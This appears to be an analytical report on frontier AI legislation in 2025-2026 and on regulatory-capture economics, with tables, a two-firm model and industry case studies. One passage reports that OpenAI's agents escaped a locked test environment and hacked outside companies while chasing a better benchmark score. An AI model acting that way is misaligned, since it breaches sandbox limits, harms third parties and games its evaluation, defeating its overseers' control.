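| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
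| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

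A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary would need to make a new finding to renew it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

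The verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards made the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so the model could pass. The signers of the pause letter wanted companies to build powerful systems only when they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Many would presumably refuse a 1% chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits.

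The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office gave the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the kind it meant. The federal rules that replaced them would have been stricter, but would have taken a year or more to arrive. In a reaction published by Capitol Releases, one group that otherwise welcomed the bill wanted the state laws to stay in force until the federal ones were ready.

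On 28 July, five days after the bill's introduction, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and over 1,200 the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research.

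In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained why so many people could sign the letter. The signers asked for the means to slow down later, which someone who opposes slowing down now can still support. They wrote "pacing" instead of "pause" and never mentioned extinction. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one rough count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

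Nate Soares, who predicts in his book that superintelligence would kill everyone, thought the statement still played down the danger. He objected that the signatories opened by calling a better future "not guaranteed", which he found a strange way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger version.

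About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development, asked for much more. *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the government could begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies might then have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving little for making models more capable. Another option was to let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

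In the longer run, the AI Futures Project preferred a legal limit on risk itself, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company each month. It admitted that this was enormously high compared with the one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that American aviation rules allow.

By December, the idea of pacing AI development had made its way into a draft bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, drafted by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government testers inside AI companies and let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

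Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte, her original partner, had not formally joined the new version. A third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

The table sets the main demands beside the laws and bills that came closest to them.

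| Demand | Closest law enacted by December 2026 | Closest proposal in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training above GPT-4's level (2023 letter) | None | Temporary emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
| Track powerful models (2023 letter) | Biden's order, until January 2025; state reporting laws since | Federal register of large developers in the FRONTIER Act |
| Outside audits (2023 letter) | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Annual audits in the FRONTIER Act |
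| Liability for harm (2023 letter) | None of the three state frontier laws adds it | SAFE AI Act |
| Make extinction risk a global priority (2023 statement) | State laws on risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Similar definition in the FRONTIER Act |
| Protect employees who warn (2024 letter) | California's SB 53 | June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act |
| Develop tools to pace AI research (2026 letter) | None | Limits on the growth of capabilities in the SAFE AI Act |

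### Did the warnings cause the laws?

The employee statement "Pacing the Frontier" could not have influenced the FRONTIER Act, which sponsors had introduced five days earlier. It also could not have influenced the three state laws, because Illinois had already signed the last of them. It could well have influenced the SAFE AI Act, which came four months later and has pacing as one of its main subjects.

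Accidents involving AI are harder to separate from warnings. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the company had paused training and that society might need time to adapt before AI advanced much further, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

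The incident came too late to shape the FRONTIER Act's text, as the printed bill is dated 22 July and the sponsors had been working on it for at least seven weeks. But it gave them an argument for the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". The incident may also have persuaded some employees to sign the statement a week later, and one OpenAI signatory mentioned recent events as a reason to spend more on safety. If the incident influenced both employees and politicians, a bill that follows an open letter may result more from the incident than from the letter.

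*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the six sponsors' reasons for the bill. All six wanted to protect the public from dangerous AI or to be seen doing so, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called the situation "a four-alarm fire". None of them mentioned extinction. Several emphasised American competitiveness, and Scott Peters of California wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork" of rules. Politicians choose their stated reasons partly to win votes, so these statements show which arguments the sponsors thought would work and are only indirect evidence of what persuaded them.

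The complaint about a patchwork of state laws suggests that warnings could have reached Congress indirectly. Campaigners helped write SB 1047, the dispute over it led to SB 53, and other states built on SB 53. Federal legislators then had a reason to replace the state laws with a single standard, whether or not they believed the warnings. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, thought it was probably no coincidence that the federal draft appeared so soon after Illinois legislators passed SB 315. It also noted that the draft expanded the Illinois bill's main innovation, the independent audit.

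The wording of the bills supports this account. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows SB 53 almost phrase by phrase, and even includes "theft by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit. Biden's order and SB 1047 had already used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Borrowed wording is good evidence that one set of drafters read another's text, but not of why they wanted a law.

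People's worries about jobs are an obvious rival explanation. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates called on governments to prepare for an economic change that could exceed the Industrial Revolution (CMS, *‘We Must Act Now’*, 2026). The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind jobs and human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that those about near-term harms such as unemployment raised concern, while messages about extinction had not produced lasting public involvement.

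The frontier laws deal with mass casualties, loss of control and stolen models, which are the concerns of the people who issue strong warnings. If voters' concerns had shaped their content, the laws would probably include rules on layoffs or AI companions. Worry about jobs may have made politicians want to regulate AI, and specialists who feared catastrophe may have had a bill ready for them.

Legislators have mostly handled child safety in separate bills. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, which parents had blamed for teenagers' suicides. It requires companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws that protect minors in place. Fiefia's bill in Utah combined child safety with other AI rules, and sponsors may have expected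 concern for children to win votes for the rest.

Opposition to data centres has the largest local following. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states by March 2025 and estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in under a year. National politicians then took up the cause. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and in June the senior Democrat on the House energy committee called for a freeze on construction.

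A freeze on data centre construction would slow AI development, so people who fear extinction and people who fear higher electricity bills can support the same measure. Sanders belongs to both groups, and appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But opponents of data centres usually want zoning decisions and cheaper electricity, and the laws on frontier AI contain neither. Local opposition probably contributed to those laws by making AI companies less popular. It also gave politicians in both parties a reason to be seen standing up to the companies, which mattered more as the November 2026 midterm elections approached.

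Public alarm did not produce quick results in Congress. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was still distant and that Trump still opposed regulation. Some senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until they controlled the House.

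Researchers could separate these causes better than the public record allows. Successive drafts and legislative staff emails would show who suggested which clause and when. To test the effect of data centres, researchers could check whether legislators with a disputed project in their district were more likely to sponsor a frontier AI bill than similar colleagues without one. They could also track legislators who had not taken a position on AI before the OpenAI incident. If these legislators moved towards regulation in the weeks after 21 July but not after 28 July, the incident would look more important than the employees' statement, although the one-week gap makes their effects hard to separate.

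### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. If so, strong warnings could have led legislators to pass laws about catastrophe instead of laws about these harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present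 harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about ordinary readers. The sample was large, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. Emma Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones. But survey respondents can say they are worried about everything without having to give anything up. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas critics often have years of news coverage in mind.

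Legislators have less room for competing concerns than survey participants do, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a governor may sign only one major AI bill in a year. The experiments do not address the version of the complaint made by Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns on fairness and accountability. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised policymakers into embracing or rejecting AI safety, when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

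California passed its catastrophe law and its chatbot law in the same session, which is one reason to doubt that the subjects compete. A fairer test would count bills, hearings and staff time on present harms, before and after 2023, in states that took up frontier AI and in similar states that did not.

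## How safety rules can favour the largest firms

Audits and safety reports cost money, which gives AI companies a reason to oppose regulation, but a company can also gain from a rule that costs its competitors more. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1970s, mostly in industries such as oil, freight and airlines. Their theories help explain why critics become suspicious when large AI companies ask for regulation.

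### Why a firm might welcome a rule

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out the regulation that governs them. A government can do things that no firm can, such as taxing people or forbidding them to trade. Stigler thought an industry might want the state to use these powers to give it money, limit new competitors, act against substitute products, and help fix prices. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine.

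Stigler expected most industries to prefer limits on competitors over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. His example was the US restrictions on oil imports at the time, which he said cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He reckoned the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

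He gave several examples of regulators who kept newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. He also compared the weight limits that 48 states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where roads were better, and where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could compete with the train.

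An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article. The first is that it overclaims in saying that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify the article with that idea.

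Stigler's theory is about industries, and his evidence shows that regulation doesn't always favour the largest firms in them. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, where a firm's influence depends on how much it produces.

Bruce Yandle, an economist, came to a similar theory after working in government. He had expected to teach regulators how to avoid costly rules, and was surprised to find that some companies feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. Yandle thought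 such coalitions succeed most often when the public is already worried about a problem, as it was about alcohol.

In this story the Baptists are sincere, and they may also be right that Sunday drinking does harm, so the bootleggers' profit isn't a reason to repeal the law. A rule that suits large firms also doesn't always come from their lobbying. Yandle noted that regulators themselves have reason to prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Such rules can be hard on small firms.

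The economists Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a firm often does better by raising its competitors' costs than by selling below cost to ruin them. A firm that sells below cost loses money while it waits for its competitors to fail. If their costs go up instead, they produce less straight away, so the firm can immediately charge more or sell more, even if none of them goes out of business. The paper's first example was a compulsory product standard, which might shut out rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

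### Two firms and one rule

A simple model shows when a firm gains from a rule that also raises its own costs. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other's quantity as given. At a cost of 10 per unit, each firm sells 30. The price is then 40, so each firm makes a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total.

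More generally, if a firm's cost is c and its rival sells r, the firm earns the most by selling (100 − c − r) ÷ 2. Solving this for both firms together gives each firm's sales:

sales = (100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) ÷ 3

The firm's profit is the square of its sales, because its profit on each unit equals the number of units it sells. The table shows the effects of a safety rule that adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and various amounts to the rival's.

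| Added to leader's cost | Added to rival's cost | Price | Leader's sales | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 9 | 44 | 31 | 961 | 625 |
| 3 | 6 | 43 | 30 | 900 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 29 | 841 | 841 |
| 3 | 0 | 41 | 28 | 784 | 961 |

The leader gains only when its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own, because the formula for a firm's sales counts its own cost twice and its rival's cost once. A rule that adds 3 to both costs hurts both firms, so a leader that supports it must have some other reason.

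Buyers pay more in every row, but the table leaves out whatever harm the rule prevents. If the product sometimes injures people, a price of 44 with fewer injuries could be better for the public than a price of 40, even though the leader profits from the change.

The "more than twice" condition belongs to this particular market. Salop and Scheffman considered a leader facing many small firms that each accept the going price. They asked how much more the leader could charge for the same quantity once the small firms' costs had risen. The leader gains if that price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost. In their formula, the price rises by this fraction of the small firms' extra cost:

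1 ÷ [1 + e ÷ (s × (1 − m))]

Here m is the leader's market share, e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the small firms then increase their output. If m and e are both 0.5 and s is 2, the price rises by two-thirds of the small firms' extra cost, so the leader gains if its own cost rises by less than that. The less buyers react to prices, the closer this fraction gets to one, and the easier it is for the leader to gain.

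### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Safety rules often impose fixed costs, such as paying lawyers and engineers to write a safety plan, which stay about the same however much a company sells. If an annual audit cost $2 million, it would take up 20% of revenue at a company with $10 million in annual sales and 0.02% at one with $10 billion.

In the two-firm example, a fixed cost of 100 for each firm does not change the price or the quantities, and each firm earns 800 instead of 900. But Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a firm can gain from a fixed cost that falls equally on everyone if the cost makes a rival leave. If the fixed cost is 900, two firms would earn nothing, so one of them has no reason to stay. If it leaves, the other sells 45 units at a price of 55 and earns 2,025, or 1,125 after the fixed cost. That is more than the 900 it earned with a rival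 and no fixed cost.

Since the two firms are identical, it is not obvious why the rival leaves and the leader stays. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm would raise its own costs only if it meant to stay, so the rival can infer that the leader will stay. Legislators who write a rule themselves send no such signal, and the weaker firm is then more likely to leave. If the rival's unit cost were 40 instead of 10, it would earn only 100 and the leader 1,600. An audit costing 150 would then drive out the rival and leave the leader with 1,875.

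Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. Peltzman also blamed the 2010 Dodd-Frank law, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, for the exit of many smaller banks. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the law can explain only part of the decline.

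Legislators can spare small firms this burden by setting a size threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the last row of the table, exempting the smaller firm lowers the leader's profit to 784 and raises the rival's to 961. If large AI companies support such laws, their aim can't be to impose compliance costs on startups, at least while the startups stay small.

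Critics don't always account for thresholds that exempt smaller firms. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson objected that audits are a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot. This is true of a rule that covers everyone, but a startup below the threshold doesn't have to pay for the audit. Erickson was writing about a possible federal approval process that depended on the size of the model. Such a process could burden a startup, because a company with little revenue may still raise enough money to train a very large model. The lowest tier of the proposed FRONTIER Act also has no revenue test, but it requires only reports, not an audit.

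A revenue threshold still leaves some companies at a disadvantage. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 2% of the revenue of a company just over a $500 million threshold and 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion. A company with $600 million in sales may also be losing money when the duties begin. The companies most affected are therefore likely to be mid-sized challengers, the ones most likely to threaten the leaders soon. A company approaching the threshold might slow its growth or sell itself to a larger one.

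Under SB 53, a developer has to count its affiliates' revenue, so a small AI laboratory that belongs to a large corporation has to comply from the start, but its parent can pay the cost. Legislators also give up some safety when they exempt small companies, because a small company can train a dangerous model.

### What happened in four industries

The theory predicts that a leading firm will support a rule that hurts its competitors more, and will do better once the rule is in force. US tobacco regulation fits this prediction better than most cases.

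Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, fought the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes all the way to the Supreme Court. Then, in February 2000, it began asking for FDA regulation, which surprised both sides of the debate, according to *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before Congress acted. Months of negotiation led to a bill. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007), a report for Congress, describes the bill as an attempt to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris, both of which supported it.

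Philip Morris said the bill would end uncertainty about regulation. A lawyer at Altria, its parent company, hoped that supporting the bill would also establish Philip Morris as the most responsible cigarette maker, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. R.J. Reynolds, Philip Morris's largest competitor, called the bill the most anti-competitive in decades. Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and Reynolds about 28%, so limits on advertising and new products would make it harder for Reynolds to catch up.

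The law, which Congress passed in June 2009, gave the FDA power over the contents and marketing of cigarettes but did not let it ban them or remove all their nicotine. Products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without approval, while most newer ones would need it. In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks argue that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing order and Philip Morris already led the market. They cite company documents showing that Philip Morris had planned for FDA regulation for more than a decade. In a 1998 paper, its lawyers wanted the government to take responsibility for informing smokers about the risks, which Glantz and colleagues read as an attempt to escape legal liability.

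Public health groups that supported the law could reasonably answer that they had opposed looser bills that Philip Morris backed in 2001, and that the later version gave the FDA more power and closed loopholes. Some parts of the law also threatened every cigarette maker. Tobacco companies' share prices fell when news made graphic health warnings on packets more likely. The size of the fall suggested that investors expected the warnings to cut the number of smokers by 2.4 to 6.9 million over ten years.

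Philip Morris was the largest American cigarette maker before the law and still is. The law may have helped to preserve its lead, but Marlboro might have stayed ahead without it. The law did not protect cigarettes from substitutes. Altria reports in its *2025 Annual Report* that more than half of American nicotine consumers now choose smoke-free products. Regulators could still restrict those substitutes later. In 2018 they threatened to take e-cigarettes off the shelves, and Altria's shares rose by nearly 7%, according to Econlib, an economics website. The rise shows that investors expected Altria to benefit, but not that Altria had asked for the threat.

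Earlier tobacco laws helped the companies in ways unrelated to rivals' costs. A 1965 law required health warnings on cigarette packets but stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising until 2009. After the companies agreed to give up television and radio advertising in 1970, broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages in reply. Glantz and colleagues say those messages had affected people more than the advertisements did. But the companies did not always win. Congress passed laws making airline flights smoke-free despite their strong opposition.

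Failures at Mattel, the largest American toy company, prompted a new safety law. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some because its suppliers in China had used lead paint. The industry's trade association then supported compulsory testing. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 set strict limits on lead and required independent laboratories to test children's products. It also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if regulators were satisfied that management could not influence the results, and in 2009 they approved several of Mattel's.

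Small toymakers had to pay outside laboratories. A $500 test would add $5 per toy in a batch of 100, but only a twentieth of a cent per toy in a batch of a million. Makers of handmade toys organised to protest. Regulators postponed much of the testing, and in 2011 Congress eased the requirements for companies that make toys in small batches. This fits Stigler's remark that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The law clearly gave Mattel an advantage in testing, but its effect on competition among toymakers is much less clear.

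DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It opposed limits for years, but in 1986 it backed an international agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amended it to end production in rich countries by 1996. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that the ban suited DuPont because many companies could make CFCs, which kept profits low, while few had the research capacity to make the more expensive substitutes.

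Some of DuPont's actions fit this account poorly. It asked for limits rather than a ban, and in early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from senators to stop making CFCs. DuPont changed its mind later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Competitors such as the British company ICI also developed substitutes, and many customers found ways to do without such gases. From 1990 Congress also taxed CFCs, taking back some of the extra profit that producers made as supplies shrank.

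The effect on competition is best documented for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside companies, or vendors, more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. They visited the sites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France.

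One week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. Of the sites that dropped either Google's advertising platform or a competing one, 98.9% kept Google's. Market concentration rose from 146 to 171 for all vendors, and from 348 to 436 for advertising vendors, on an index that adds up the squares of all the vendors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and ten equal firms score 1,000.

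The two largest advertising vendors gained market share, but not necessarily more business. Their share of all links between sites and advertising vendors rose from 18.7% to 21.7%. But the average site cut its advertising vendors from 4.39 to 3.33, so the two leaders together lost about 12% of their links, while smaller vendors lost a larger proportion of theirs. The study did not measure prices or revenue.

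The effect also faded by the end of 2018, when the number of vendors per site and overall concentration were back to about their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites outside the law's reach, and vendor use had been growing before the law. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. It is therefore hard to tell whether the law's effect wore off because of weak enforcement or was hidden by ordinary growth.

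The large American technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR while the European Union was drafting it, so they did not seek the larger market share that the law gave them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because their products were better or carried a lower risk of breaking the law. Something similar could happen in AI even if a revenue threshold exempts small developers. A hospital choosing between two AI developers might prefer the one that has passed an audit, although the other is too small for the rules to require one.

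### What would prove capture

These cases show why a firm's gain from a rule is weak evidence that the firm captured it. Stigler thought researchers should work out a law's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method because every regulation helps some people more than others, so a search for winners will always find some. They also think that a motive isn't enough to show capture.

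Carpenter and Moss set out three things needed to prove capture:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry that was meant to produce the shift, and effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Scholars have often accepted much weaker evidence that an industry captured its regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. He predicted that the commission enforcing it would come to share the railways' views. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

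Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades, does not fully meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss think it probably comes closer than any other American case, but they find the evidence incomplete that the airlines caused the board's policy. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely leave records of their attempts to influence officials. They prefer that risk to finding capture where there is none, which they think people currently do far too often.

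Judged this way, the GDPR was not captured by the vendors whose shares it increased, since the largest of them had tried to weaken it. The CFC treaty does not count as capture either. DuPont may have profited from it, but the treaty protected the ozone layer, so it is hard to argue that it moved policy away from the public interest. Showing that the toy law was captured would require evidence about who asked for the clause on company laboratories and whether those laboratories were any less reliable.

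The tobacco law comes closest to meeting the standard, because documents show what Philip Morris wanted and there is a record of its negotiations. It is still disputed whether the law moved policy away from the public interest. It probably served the public better than having no FDA regulation at all, but Glantz and colleagues thought Congress could have passed a stronger law after the 2008 election, when tobacco's opponents had more power than they did when they negotiated the deal.

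Carpenter and Moss distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without any. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement. If Philip Morris captured the tobacco law, the capture was probably weak, and the sensible remedy would be to amend the law rather than repeal it.

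The public interest is hard to define, and people who disagree about it will also disagree about whether an industry has captured a regulator. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging regulators by what the legislature intended when it passed the law. This test works when an agency enforces a law badly, but not when an industry helped to write the law, because the text may already reflect the industry's wishes.

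For AI laws, proof would have to concern particular clauses. To prove that a company had a needless safety certificate added to a bill, an accuser would have to show that the requirement does little to prevent catastrophes, that earlier drafts protected the public better, and that the company pressed for the change. The company's market share after the law passed could not prove this.

Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard when companies weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture. This can happen when a weak federal rule displaces stricter state ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federally chartered savings institutions. Similarly, an AI company could benefit if a federal law overrode stricter state laws. It would save money even if the law didn't raise its rivals' costs.

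## The charge that AI companies profit from their own warnings

Critics on the right and the left accuse AI companies of profiting from their own warnings, but disagree about how. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that its competitors cannot meet. Critics on the left more often say that the warnings attract investors and distract legislators from harm that AI already does, which helps the companies avoid strict rules. An AI company's lobbying against regulation therefore weakens Sacks's case and strengthens the argument from the left.

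### The case from the right

The quarrel began with *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that something complex was happening inside AI systems that nobody could fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". Sacks attacked the company on X the next day, 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups.

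Governor Newsom had signed California's SB 53 two weeks earlier. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI said it could "live with it", but only after the bill had passed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused AI safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". The FRONTIER Act in Congress later borrowed much of SB 53's wording, so he was right that a state law could influence federal legislation.

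The dispute flared up again in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosted, that several people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predict that the company might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account was second-hand, and nobody has produced a recording or a named witness.

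Sacks said a government agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Americans associate the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses drivers, with long queues. Sacks expected that AI models would have to wait in similar queues while Chinese companies carried on without the same limits. He also thought frontier AI was too powerful for a few organisations to control.

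Anthropic's own statements give the charge some support. In October 2025 Amodei said the company had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold in SB 53, and he later wrote that it had helped craft the state laws it supported. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic already followed much of that practice, so such laws would require it to change little.

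Legislators may also depend on the companies to explain the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes how officials who know they don't understand the technology seek advice from dominant firms that have a stake in the answer.

Some people with a stake in Anthropic share the worry. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported in September 2026 that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, thought the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favoured could create an oligopoly. Lonsdale would presumably profit if Anthropic were part of that oligopoly, although he also invests in other technology companies.

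### The case from the left

In May 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* called Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, a "pitch deck" as well as a warning. The claim that AI is the most consequential technology in history also suggests to investors that it may be worth a great deal of money, and customers who hear that Anthropic is the responsible company have a reason to choose it. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei published the essay.

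The dates are weak evidence, because a company would almost certainly need more than 17 days to arrange a deal that large. Investors also had a more ordinary reason to be interested in Anthropic. Its revenue was growing quickly, partly because programmers wanted its coding tools, and had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. Warnings may have added to its reputation, but nobody has measured how many customers they brought in.

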